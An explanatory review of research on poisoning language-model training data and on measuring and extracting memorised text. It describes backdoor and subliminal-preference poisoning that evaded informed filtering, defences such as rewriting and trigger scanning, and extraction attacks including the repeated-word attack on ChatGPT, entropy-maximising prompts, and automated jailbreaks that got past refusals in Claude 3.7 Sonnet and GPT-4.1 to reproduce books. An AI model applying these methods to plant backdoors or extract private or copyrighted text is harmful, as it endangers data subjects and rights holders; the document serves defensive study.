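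The trained classifier sorted examples into five groups, one clean and four poisoned, and got about 30 percent right, where guessing would get 20. Filtering seems to fail because each example carries too faint a trace of the teacher's preference to justify deleting it, while fine-tuning adds up the traces from thousands of examples. Filtering with this classifier stopped the Stalin attack on GPT-4.1 Mini but left the other three attacks at 34 to 56 percent. Draganov and colleagues suspect that models share associations between subjects and wording habits, which could carry the signal from one model family to another and let it survive a paraphrase. They haven't identified the features responsible.

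The poison's effect depended on its share of the data, as one would expect if it works by accumulation. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 was as potent as one with 4,000 among 10,000, whereas some backdoors need a nearly constant number of poisoned examples regardless of dataset size. In the main experiments, every example was poisoned. An attacker therefore has to supply most or all of a dataset, which is feasible for someone who publishes one for others to download but not for someone who slips a few tickets into an archive. Answers to open-ended prompts also carried the signal much better than answers to narrower ones, presumably because they leave more room for choices of wording.

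The team also made a backdoor version. The teacher rephrased prompts with a hint of admiration for Reagan and wrote answers with a hint of admiration for Catholicism, and the researchers mixed 25,000 of these examples with 25,000 clean ones. The trained models named Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan. This effect also persisted after the fully informed review and the paraphrasing.

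Testing the finished models worked better than filtering the data, but only for the version without a trigger. When the researchers asked those models directly about their preferences, a judging model flagged a problem every time, compared with 30 percent of the time for a clean model. Direct questions were much less effective on the backdoor version. Petri, an automated tool that uses one model to question another, barely distinguished either version from a clean model.

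These results complicate Anthropic's view that poisoning is "somewhat defense-favored". Anthropic reasons that the attacker has to commit to the poison first, and the defender can then inspect both the dataset and the model. In *Phantom Transfer*, the defender inspected the dataset with complete knowledge of the attack and still couldn't pick out the poison. The defender's remaining advantage is that it can inspect the model and refuse data from sources it has no reason to trust.

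### Rewriting the training data

Rewriting has done better against more conventional poison. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, have a language model rewrite every training example before fine-tuning. For each example, their program retrieves the most similar texts from a collection of harmless ones. It gives these to the rewriting model along with the example and general safety instructions, so the model has samples of safe phrasing to imitate. Halloran and Bhatt prove that, under their assumptions, adding the harmless texts makes a harmless result more likely. The proof gives no minimum size for the improvement, so the evidence that the method works well comes mainly from the experiments.

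The researchers planted five known kinds of backdoor in each of four open models with 1 to 8 billion weights and measured how often prompts containing the trigger led to harmful answers. They timed the defences against one of these attacks on the largest model.

| Defence | Average attack success | Total running time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 4.7 minutes |
| Rewriting with harmless examples | 30.7% | 6.5 minutes |
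| Rewriting with instructions only | 40.2% | 5.3 minutes |
| CROW, which changes the training procedure | 68.6% | 9.2 minutes |
| CleanGen, which checks tokens as the model writes | 49.0% | 33.7 minutes |

Rewriting with harmless examples increased the running time by 38.5 percent. Models fine-tuned on a rewritten version of a clean instruction dataset had average scores on seven standard tests that matched those of models fine-tuned on the original, or were up to 2.4 points higher. Rewriting also reduced the harm from poisoned data without a trigger. That data had raised the share of harmful requests Llama-3.1-8B complied with from 2.1 to 72.0 percent, and rewriting lowered it to 33.4 percent.

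A backdoor that still works three times in ten is serious, and the rate ranged from 16.5 percent on a Qwen model to 44.6 percent on the largest Llama. The costs come from a small fine-tuning job, so they are a poor guide to the cost of rewriting trillions of tokens for pretraining.

Rewriting worked against Halloran and Bhatt's poison because it taught openly harmful answers, which gave the rewriting model something to remove. *Phantom Transfer*'s attack resisted rewriting. Its answers were already harmless, and a paraphrase that keeps their meaning may keep enough of their slant for the attack to work. When Graf and colleagues rewrote web pages, the method likewise worked better against gibberish than against planted claims. Rewriting is therefore a reasonable defence for the support company against a ticket that teaches harmful compliance, but it would help against the planted refund promise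 only if the rewriting model happened to change the phrase or drop the promise.

### Searching a finished model for its trigger

A company that downloads a model usually can't examine the data it was trained on. Trigger in the Haystack, a scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues introduced in 2026, instead has the suspect model generate text without a prompt, in the hope that it will reproduce a trigger it memorised from the poisoned examples.

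*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that premise on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and even that one wouldn't have triggered it. When the researchers ranked the texts with their own method, which scores differences in internal activations, the related text came second, between two texts of meaningless numbers. This was a hard case for the scanner because a topic has no exact wording to memorise. A fixed string that appears in hundreds of poisoned documents should be more likely to surface.

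Other methods examine a model's internal activations while it processes a prompt. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched language after a trigger, using sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Those features didn't necessarily control the switch, but suppressing certain other features stopped it. The researchers already knew the trigger and could compare prompts with and without it, which a suspicious customer couldn't do. Results for simpler detectors are mixed. Halloran and Bhatt cite work from 2024 in which a linear probe, a basic classifier trained on activations, could detect sleeper-agent behaviour. They also cite a 2025 study that found such detection brittle and dependent on how much of the training data was poisoned.

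One repair uses a known backdoor to remove an unknown one without having to search for it. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, running 115 experiments on agents built from one 8-billion-weight model. The defender first plants a new backdoor, then trains the model to behave normally when the new backdoor's trigger appears. Planting the new backdoor erased the original about 56 percent of the time. In other runs, the original survived in whole or in part, or its trigger began to set off the defender's planted action instead of the attacker's. The second step removed nearly everything that was left, and the original attack's success rate fell below 5 percent in 35 of 40 detailed measurements.

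Backdoors were harder to remove when one model contained several, and the first step erased only about 36 percent of them. The repaired models also kept some internal traces of the original trigger even when they behaved properly. It is unclear whether later training could turn those traces back into a working backdoor. Even if a repair usually works, it is hard for developers to certify when they can't test the trigger it was meant to disable.

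### Records of where data came from

Draganov and colleagues recommend supplementing audits of the dataset and the finished model with provenance records, which show where each piece of data came from and who changed it. Researchers have tested this much less than filtering, but it doesn't depend on finding something suspicious in an answer, which the filters failed to do. If the records show that an unknown party's model wrote all the answers in a dataset, a developer can keep the prompts and have a trusted model write new answers. That should remove the basic form of Phantom Transfer, which poisoned only the answers, but not the backdoor version, which also altered the prompts.

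Records of who edited each ticket also make it easier to clean up after an attack is discovered. If the support company learned that one contractor had planted the refund ticket, it could remove every ticket that the contractor had edited and retrain, without having to work out which others were bad. If it had no such records, it would have to discard the whole archive or rely on a filter to find the bad tickets.

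Records of where web text came from are less detailed. A crawler can store a page's address, the date it copied the page and a cryptographic fingerprint, but none of these identifies who wrote a comment on the page. A reputable site's address could also make a planted comment look more trustworthy than it is.

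## How much training data does a model memorise, and how is it measured?

Nobody planted the customer's phone number in the support tickets, so checking who edited each ticket wouldn't identify it as a risk. Whether it can leak depends on how strongly the model memorised it and how hard someone tries to recover it. For other text, measured memorisation varies widely. The open model OLMo 2 32B reproduces between 0.6 and 2.6 percent of Wikipedia passages from its training data, depending on the test, while Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has memorised nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel.

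Researchers mostly measure memorisation through extraction, as Cooper (2026) explains in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. They can therefore miss text that is in the weights but that their prompts don't extract.

### Discoverable and extractable memorisation

The two standard definitions appear side by side in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023). Let X be the training set and Gen(p) the text that a model generates from a prompt p. A passage x is discoverably memorised if it follows some prefix p in the training data and the model completes it from that prefix:

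p‖x ∈ X and Gen(p) = x,

where ‖ joins two strings. The passage is extractably memorised if

x ∈ X and Gen(p) = x, for some p that an attacker can construct without access to X.

The company with the support chatbot could run the first test by typing in the customer's ticket up to the phone number. An outsider who has never seen the ticket has to find another prompt that makes the model output the number.

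Before 2023, the two measures gave very different results. Tests with true prefixes of about 50 tokens suggested that many models had memorised roughly 1 percent of their training data. In the 2021 attack on GPT-2, researchers confirmed only about 600 memorised passages from 40 gigabytes of text. True prefixes may have been far better prompts than anything an attacker could devise, or the attack may have recovered much more than the researchers could confirm, since they had to search the web by hand for each suspicious output.

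Nasr and colleagues found that the second explanation was mostly right. They kept the old attack, which prompts a model with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia, but automated the checking. For models with public training data, they built a suffix array, which lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. A program can then look up an output like a word in a dictionary. They generated a billion tokens from each model and counted the 50-token strings that also appeared in its training data.

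| Model | Share of output tokens that were memorised | Different 50-token strings recovered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion weights | 0.16% | 365,000 |
| GPT-Neo, 6 billion | 0.22% | 591,000 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 0.45% | 811,000 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 0.55% | 1,281,000 |
| RedPajama, 3 billion | 0.77% | 1,597,000 |
| RedPajama, 7 billion | 1.44% | 2,900,000 |

The percentages are shares of the models' output, not of the training data. A model that printed the same software licence thousands of times would score high while revealing almost nothing. The number of different memorised strings is more informative, but it keeps growing as the model generates more text.

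To estimate the total, the team first considered a method that ecologists use to count fish. Ecologists catch and mark N fish, later catch K more, and if L of those are marked, estimate that the lake holds NK/L fish. This assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch, but a model produces some memorised strings far more often than others, so the method undercounts. A statistical estimator that allows for unequal frequencies was more accurate but still too low. From the first billion tokens, it predicted at least 3.6 million strings for the larger GPT-Neo model, but the team found more than 30 million after generating 500 times as much text.

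Part of the gap between the two measures remained. In one set of passages, the larger GPT-Neo model could complete 5,010 from their true prefixes, but only 1,799 of these, or 36 percent, appeared in several hundred billion tokens of output from random prompts. That output also contained 618 passages that the prefix test had missed, so even a tester who has all the training data can underestimate what an attacker might recover.

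### Why 50 tokens?

A short match is weak evidence of memorisation, because two people can easily write the same five words. Nasr and colleagues tested how long an accidental match can be by looking for overlaps in news articles written after the largest training set was compiled. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens. They doubled that figure to be cautious, and 50 tokens, or about 37 English words, is now the usual minimum. They also excluded repetitive output such as blank space and lists of numbers.

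The 50-token threshold works better for prose than for secrets such as phone numbers. It uses length as a rough measure of how hard a text is to guess. A phone number is much shorter than 50 tokens, but its digits are close to random, so a model is unlikely to guess them all. A test for leaked phone numbers therefore needs a different way to rule out luck.

### False positives and negative controls

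A false positive is a passage that a test counts as memorised although the model produced it for another reason, perhaps because the prompt gave it away or the text is easy to predict. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tried a published method that searches for a prompt that is shorter than the target text and makes the model produce it. With Llama 2 13B, the method found such a prompt for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's famous line about missing all the shots you don't take. It also found one for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained. The method therefore can't show that the model memorised Gretzky's line, although the model may well have done so.

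The Brunson test is a negative control. The researchers ran the same procedure on text the model could not have memorised, so any success is a false positive. They also ran a larger control, using 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in OLMo 2's training data and 5,000 from articles dated after the data was collected. They gave the 32-billion-weight version of the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it continued the passage correctly.

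| Length of the continuation | Reproduced from training articles | False-positive rate from later articles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

At 10 tokens, about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be due to the text being predictable. At 50 tokens, the only apparent false positive was a passage that turned out to match text in the training data.

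The same comparison can be applied to one passage at a time. The researchers score how probable the model finds the passage, score N controls in the same way, and calculate

p̂ = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1).

A small p̂ means that almost no unseen text of the same kind scores as high. With 5,000 controls, p̂ can't fall below about 0.02 percent, so a stricter test needs more controls. The support company could test the phone number by comparing its score with those of numbers from tickets kept out of training. If the customer's number scored no higher, the company would have no evidence that the model had memorised it. This wouldn't prove that the number was safe, because another prompt might still extract it.

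### Repeated attempts and near matches

Most early tests used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next token. Each prompt then gives only one answer, which either reproduces the training passage or doesn't. Chatbots usually pick among likely tokens at random, so a prompt that fails once can succeed on a later attempt. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) therefore measure the probability that the model produces the passage.

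Suppose that a model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9 when all the earlier tokens are correct. The probability of producing the whole passage in one attempt is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.00515,

or about half a percent. But the probability that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.00515)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994.

If each token has a probability of 0.99, a single attempt succeeds about 60 percent of the time, since 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605. A small difference per token therefore separates text that takes hundreds of attempts from text that usually appears on the first or second. In general, if one attempt succeeds with probability q, reaching an overall probability P takes

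n ≥ log(1 − P) / log(1 − q)

attempts. Researchers don't need to make them all. They can run the model once over the true passage and multiply the probabilities it gives to each token.

Greedy decoding can miss a passage because of one token. In an example from Pythia 12B, the model's most likely token was correct for the first 36 tokens, but the correct 37th token was only the second most likely. Greedy decoding therefore picked a wrong token and never returned to the passage. With random sampling, the model produced the entire passage 16.2 percent of the time.

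Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which was in Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3 percent of them from the model with 2.8 billion weights, while the maximum with unlimited sampling was 9.04 percent. For the model with 12 billion weights, the figures were 3.07 and 16.07 percent. With so many attempts, a model could reproduce an email by chance, so the team repeated the test on the smaller model with emails it had not seen. Even with 500,000 attempts, only 0.3 percent of these emails had a 90 percent chance of being reproduced, compared with 4.4 percent of the training emails.

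An attacker has no original to compare all these attempts with, but anyone can check a phone number by calling it.

Exact matching misses copies with trivial changes, such as a space before a dash. A passage has an enormous number of these near copies, and estimating their total probability by sampling could take 100,000 attempts per passage. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) search only the most probable continuations, which takes about as much computation as 20 attempts. The result is a minimum because the search may miss some copies. They applied this method to 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B.

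| Method | Exact copies only | Up to five tokens changed, added or removed |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% per attempt | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Results on 5,000 newer passages stayed near zero. The choice of method changed the measured rate fourfold on the same model and text, so comparing percentages from different studies is risky.

### What raises memorisation?

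Researchers can extract more training data when the model is larger, the text is repeated in the training set, or the prompt is longer. The classic evidence is *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which tested GPT-Neo models on a sample that deliberately included many repeated passages. This sample makes the percentages extracted unusually high, so the trends matter more than the percentages themselves.

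A model ten times as large completed about 19 percentage points more of the passages. Larger models are also better at predicting text in general, so to check whether that explained the trend, the team ran the same test on GPT-2, which was trained on different data. A GPT-2 model completed about 6 percent of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 percent. GPT-2's results also didn't improve much with size, so better prediction explains little of the trend.

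The share of passages that the models completed rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies in the training data. The models seldom reproduced text that appeared only a few times, but they did reproduce some of it, so removing duplicates can't eliminate memorisation. In the support archive, a model is far more likely to memorise the company's helpline number, which closes every reply, than a number that one customer gave once. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes evidence that models can assemble a memorised passage from versions that only partly overlap, and that simpler, more predictable text is easier to memorise.

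Longer prompts reveal more of what a model has memorised, although its weights stay the same. The GPT-Neo model with 6 billion weights completed 33 percent of the passages after 50 tokens of context and 65 percent after 450. However, *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2024) found passages that came out only with a shorter prompt, a smaller model or an earlier version of the same model. An attacker can exploit these exceptions by combining attacks across these settings, which extracted up to twice as much as a single attack.

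Training choices also affect how much a model memorises. Nasr and colleagues found that models trained on more text for their size tended to memorise more, and developers often train small models this way to make them more capable. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that much of the memorisation in Pythia-1B happened early in training. The type of model can matter too. Diffusion language models start with blanks and fill them in over several steps, instead of writing from left to right. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, found that these leaked much less memorised personal information than ordinary models.

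### Books in open-weight models

A model can have a low average rate of memorisation and still have memorised some texts completely. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a 41-billion-token collection of Portuguese web pages, reports that a model trained on it rarely repeated the pages. Given the first half of a document, the model matched six or fewer consecutive words of the rest in over 99 percent of cases. This result is reassuring about a typical page, but it doesn't rule out that the model memorised a particular one.

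In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) instead measured memorisation one book at a time. They tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used for training. They chose half of the 200 at random and picked the rest to include popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors suing Meta.

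For each book, the researchers took a window of 100 tokens, used the first 50 as the prompt and calculated the probability that the model would produce the other 50. They repeated this to the end of the book, moving the window forward ten characters each time. Coverage is the share of the book's characters that fall inside at least one continuation whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The table compares the first Harry Potter novel with *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers suing Meta.

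| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

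Most of the 200 books, like *Sandman Slim*, showed little memorisation. Random passages from Books3 had an average extraction rate of about 0.6 percent for Llama 3.1 70B, although the model had memorised virtually all of George Orwell's *1984*. Model size doesn't explain the differences between developers' models. At the study's usual threshold of 0.1 percent, coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1 percent in Llama 3.1 70B but 5.8 percent in Alibaba's slightly larger Qwen 2.5 72B.

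Prompt length made a large difference for some books. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5 percent with 50-token prompts to nearly 80 percent with 800-token prompts. A model may therefore have memorised most of a book even when the standard test finds little of it.

As a negative control for these results, the team ran the procedure on books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training data ended. In one of these novels, excluding the copyright notice and popular quotations, the most likely passage had a probability less than a trillionth of the 0.1 percent threshold.

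Each prompt in the test is a piece of the book, so high coverage doesn't mean that someone without the book could recover it. For Harry Potter, the researchers instead gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of the first chapter and had it write 50 tokens at a time, using its own output as the next prompt. They used beam search, which follows several probable continuations at once and keeps the best. The only other help was a heading such as "Chapter Three" whenever the model tried to stop at the end of a chapter. The model produced the whole 304-page book almost word for word, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. This was an extreme case, and the model was open, so the researchers controlled the decoding and faced no provider safeguards.

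### Memorised but out of reach

The 0.1 percent threshold is cautious, and a lower one finds more memorised text. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues set the threshold for each book by testing a newer book by the same author. They counted a passage in the older book as memorised if it scored higher than every passage in the newer one. For *The Hunger Games*, the control was Suzanne Collins's 2025 novel *Sunrise on the Reaping*, without its quotations from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model could have learned elsewhere.

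By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games*, but almost nothing of a fourth book, *Killer Instinct*. A threshold based on one control book may be too low, since another book might contain a more predictable sentence. But when the team raised the threshold by a factor of 100,000, the first two figures fell only to 55.6 and 46.4 percent.

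The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. Even at the highest, an attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing the passage, which would take almost seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose to call a passage extractably memorised only if it passes the comparison with unseen text and a realistic number of attempts will almost certainly produce it. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, the extractable share of *The Da Vinci Code* was 12.3 percent for exact copies and at least 18.7 percent for near copies.

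The smaller figures are more relevant to someone worried about a leak, but they depend on the prompts and decoding methods researchers know today. The larger figure is a better guide to how much a future method might extract.

### Facts and membership

Tests for verbatim copying don't measure which facts a model has learned. A model can learn from thousands of reviews that Harry Potter goes to a school called Hogwarts without storing any one review. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) explains that the weights hold statistical relationships, and that memorisation occurs when these are strong enough for the model to regenerate a specific work. The support chatbot might reveal in its own words that a customer had fallen behind on her bills, and a search for 50-token matches would not detect it. A phone number is both a fact and a fixed string, so someone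 could get it either by asking a question or by supplying the start of the ticket.

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a text tries to learn only whether it was in the training set. This can still do harm. If the training set consists of letters to a debt adviser, confirming that a text was in it reveals that the writer asked for help with debt.

A valid extraction also proves that the text was in the training data, because a model can't memorise text it wasn't trained on. A failed extraction doesn't prove that the text was absent, since models don't memorise most of what they train on. Even a successful extraction may not identify the source. Microsoft's Phi 4 did not train on whole copyrighted books, yet it reproduced several passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* when Cooper and colleagues tested it. The passages were famous quotations, including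 lines from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, which the model could have learned from many other sources.

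## Can memorised text be extracted from deployed chatbots?

Most measurements of memorisation come from open models, which continue whatever text a researcher gives them. Deployed chatbots are harder to attack. Their software wraps each message in a conversation format, so the model starts a reply instead of continuing the user's text, and alignment training may have taught it to refuse requests for private or copyrighted material. The provider can also hide token probabilities and filter prompts and answers. Researchers have still extracted more than 10,000 passages from ChatGPT and nearly complete novels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both results come from models that are now old, and most attempts to extract books recovered a tenth of the text or less.

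### The repeated-word attack on ChatGPT

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues adapted an attack that had worked on open models to test ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5 Turbo. They gave the model short random snippets from the web and asked it to repeat and continue them. Only 0.02 percent of the 50 million tokens it generated were in passages that matched known web text for at least 50 tokens, the usual standard for memorisation. The figure was 0.85 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related OpenAI model that doesn't hold conversations. This test alone made it seem that alignment training had almost stopped the model from revealing memorised text.

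The team then asked the model to repeat a single word forever. It wrote the word up to several hundred times, then drifted into unrelated text. Much of this text was nonsense, but some matched web pages word for word. Memorised text made up about 3 percent of the output, 150 times the rate under the first attack. For $200 in query fees, the team collected more than 10,000 different memorised passages. The longest, from a website's terms of service, was over 4,000 characters long. Others included paragraphs from novels, whole poems, computer code and a bitcoin address.

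OpenAI had not published its training data, so the researchers combined four large public datasets into a 9-terabyte collection and automatically searched it for matches to the model's output. The search missed anything the model had memorised from pages outside the collection. When the team checked 494 outputs by hand with Google, it found 150 on the web, but the automatic search had caught only 70 of them. The real number of memorised passages was therefore probably about twice the reported number.

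The team would have extracted more text with a larger budget. They estimated statistically that there were at least 1.5 million memorised 50-token strings in total. They think the true figure is closer to hundreds of millions, or about a gigabyte of text, but this is only a rough guess because it assumes ChatGPT's output would follow the same curve as an open model's.

The team examined 15,000 outputs for personal data and found that 16.9 percent contained memorised details such as phone numbers, email addresses and birthdays. When an output seemed to contain personal details, they were genuine 85.8 percent of the time. An attacker could therefore have trusted most of these details without having the originals to check them against. But the attacker could not have controlled whose details appeared, so finding a particular customer's phone number would have depended on chance.

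In a follow-up test, the researchers took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted, gave the chatbot all but the last 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it could finish them. It completed only 3.5 percent exactly, although it had already produced every passage under the other prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct completed 75 percent. The two models had probably been fine-tuned differently, so the passages they shared most likely came from pretraining and stayed in both models through later training. A developer who ran this standard memorisation test only on the finished chatbot would have missed nearly all of them.

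### Why did the model drift?

Nobody has fully explained why a model asked to repeat a word can drift into other text. Nasr and colleagues could measure the drift on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct because OpenAI revealed that model's token probabilities. When the repeated word was a single token, the probability of another repetition fell from 90 percent to below 0.1 percent soon after 250 repetitions. When the word had two or three tokens, the probability stayed above 99 percent even after several thousand repetitions. The team cannot explain this difference.

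The paper's best guess is that a long run of repetitions acts like the special token that separates documents in pretraining. Developers pack several documents into one training sequence with this token between them, and the model learns to ignore everything before it when predicting what follows. OpenAI prevents users from typing the token, but repetition may have a similar effect, causing the model to ignore the conversation and start a new document. In the open model LLaMA 7B, the internal signals for a repeated token came to resemble those for the token that marks the start of a text. However, LLaMA 7B did not produce training data when it drifted from the repetition, so this evidence supports the idea of a reset but does not show that a reset causes a leak.

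*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) gives some support for the second step. The researchers generated text from three open models that had not been trained to chat, using no prompt beyond the marker that starts a document. In three of four pairings of a model with a training dataset, this produced about as much training text as prompting with the first 50 tokens of real training documents, or more. Most of this text was material that occurs many times on the web, such as software licences, code and page templates.

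Ordinary sentences drew out much less memorised text. Barmina and colleagues prompted models with everyday sentences and sentences on subjects close to the training data, excluding any that appeared word for word in that data. At most 0.03 percent of the outputs were complete copies of a training passage at least 50 tokens long, compared with 0.14 to 0.52 percent when the prompt was a real opening. The prompts were not a sample of what people type into chatbots, but the comparison suggests that a model leaks far more when it has nothing to respond to than when it continues an ordinary sentence.

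### Leakage and uncertainty

Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, looked for a sign that a drifting model was about to produce training text. They measured entropy, which expresses how uncertain a model is about its next token. If the model gives each possible token u a probability p(u), the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p(u) log₂ p(u).

The entropy is 0 bits when a model assigns all the probability to one next token, and 10 bits when it splits the probability equally among 1,024 tokens.

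In one experiment, Llama 2 70B received 500 prompts to repeat a token, and in 78 percent of cases it eventually stopped repeating. Entropy rose sharply and stayed high just before the model produced memorised text. When the model produced nonsense or kept repeating, any rise was usually smaller or shorter.

Ko and colleagues then tried to create this state deliberately. Their Confusion-Inducing Attacks search for a short string of tokens that keeps the model's average entropy as high as possible across successive tokens. The string usually looks like gibberish. The table gives the share of 500 responses that contained an exact 50-token match with public training datasets.

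| Prompt | Llama 1 65B | Llama 2 70B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated word | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Random tokens | 7.4% | 10.8% | 1.2% |
| String chosen to maximise entropy | 16.0% | 22.2% | 6.0% |

Raising the entropy produced at least twice as much leakage as random tokens did, which is good evidence that uncertainty and leakage are connected. The observation that inspired the attack is less secure. On Llama 2 70B, the repeated-word prompts produced an exact match only once in 500 responses, so the pattern may rest on very few cases. The researchers describe high entropy as seemingly necessary for this kind of leak but not sufficient.

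The attack did much worse on models with alignment training. On the chat version of Llama 2 70B, the high-entropy strings produced exact matches in 1.2 percent of responses, the same rate as random tokens. To extract more text, the team first fine-tuned the models on questions paired with irrelevant answers, which weakened their alignment. Exact matches then rose to between 2.8 and 6.0 percent on three aligned models. The paper's introduction gives 18.8 and 10.6 percent for two of them, but those rates count 50-token passages with up to ten tokens wrong.

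Ko and colleagues tested only models whose weights they could download, because searching for a confusing string requires access to the model's internal calculations. They also sent their prompts to the aligned models without the usual chat format. Someone typing into a commercial chatbot can't access those calculations or remove the chat format, so the attack is more useful for explaining leaks, or for developers auditing their own models, than for attacking deployed systems directly.

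The repeated-word prompt has not worked on other models either. Nasr and colleagues say it failed on every other production model they had tried by late 2023, and it extracted nothing from the three aligned Llama models in Ko and colleagues' tests. Nasr's team told OpenAI about the attack on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. They thank the company for helping to mitigate the problem but don't describe what it changed.

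### Extracting a chosen book

The repeated-word attack doesn't let the attacker choose which text to extract, but Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) targeted specific books in *Extracting books from production language models*. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they tried to extract thirteen books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Eleven were under copyright in the United States, and the other two, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, were in the public domain. The team picked most of the thirteen because the open model Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them heavily, so the results provide little evidence about an average book.

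In the first of the procedure's two phases, the researchers gave the model part of a book's opening, usually from the first sentence or two, and asked it to continue the text exactly. They compared the answer with the rest of the opening, which they had held back. To pass, the model had to reproduce an unbroken run of words at least 60 percent as long as the held-back part. If that part was 20 words long, the model needed at least 12 of them in a row.

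Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly with requests for memorised text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so researchers used an automated jailbreak that randomly alters a request and resubmits it until one version succeeds or it reaches 10,000 attempts. For the first Harry Potter novel, this took 258 attempts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5,179 on GPT-4.1. Even GPT-4.1's guardrails are weak protection when a program can make thousands of attempts.

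In the second phase, the researchers repeatedly asked the model to continue until it refused, it signalled the end of the book, or they reached the limit on requests. They supplied no more of the book's text, so the model generated everything after the opening.

As a control, the team tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models. None of the models got past the first phase. They also all failed on *The Duchess War*, a romance old enough to have been in the training data. Because the control novel never reached the second phase, it couldn't show how often long outputs match a book by accident. The scoring protects against accidental matches by ignoring short ones.

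### How the score works

A model that reproduces a novel will drop a word here and change a comma there, so the researchers needed a score that tolerates small differences but doesn't count common phrases. They call it near-verbatim recall. A program first finds all the runs of words that appear in the same order in the book and in the model's output. It joins runs separated by no more than two words and discards anything shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining pieces if they are no more than ten words apart and discards anything shorter than 100 words. If the surviving passages contain m matched words and the book has |B| words, then

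near-verbatim recall = m / |B|.

Suppose that a book has 10,000 words and the surviving passages are 1,200 and 300 words long. The score is

(1,200 + 300) / 10,000 = 15 percent.

An isolated 80-word match would add nothing to the count, although it is about twice as long as the usual 50-token minimum. But two 60-word matches separated by five altered words would join into one passage and add 120 words, excluding the altered ones.

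These rules make the score conservative. It can miss passages that the model produced in the wrong order, and it counts each part of the book only once even if the model repeated it. It also excludes imitation, so GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones* despite writing pages with the right characters and events in its own words. The researchers noticed thousands of words of this kind across all four models, but did not try to measure them.

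### From whole novels to nothing

Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8 percent of the first Harry Potter novel nearly verbatim, compared with 76.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent for Grok 3 and 4.0 percent for GPT-4.1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced at least 94 percent of George Orwell's *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, and at least 32 percent of three more books. Most combinations of model and book, however, gave 10 percent or less.

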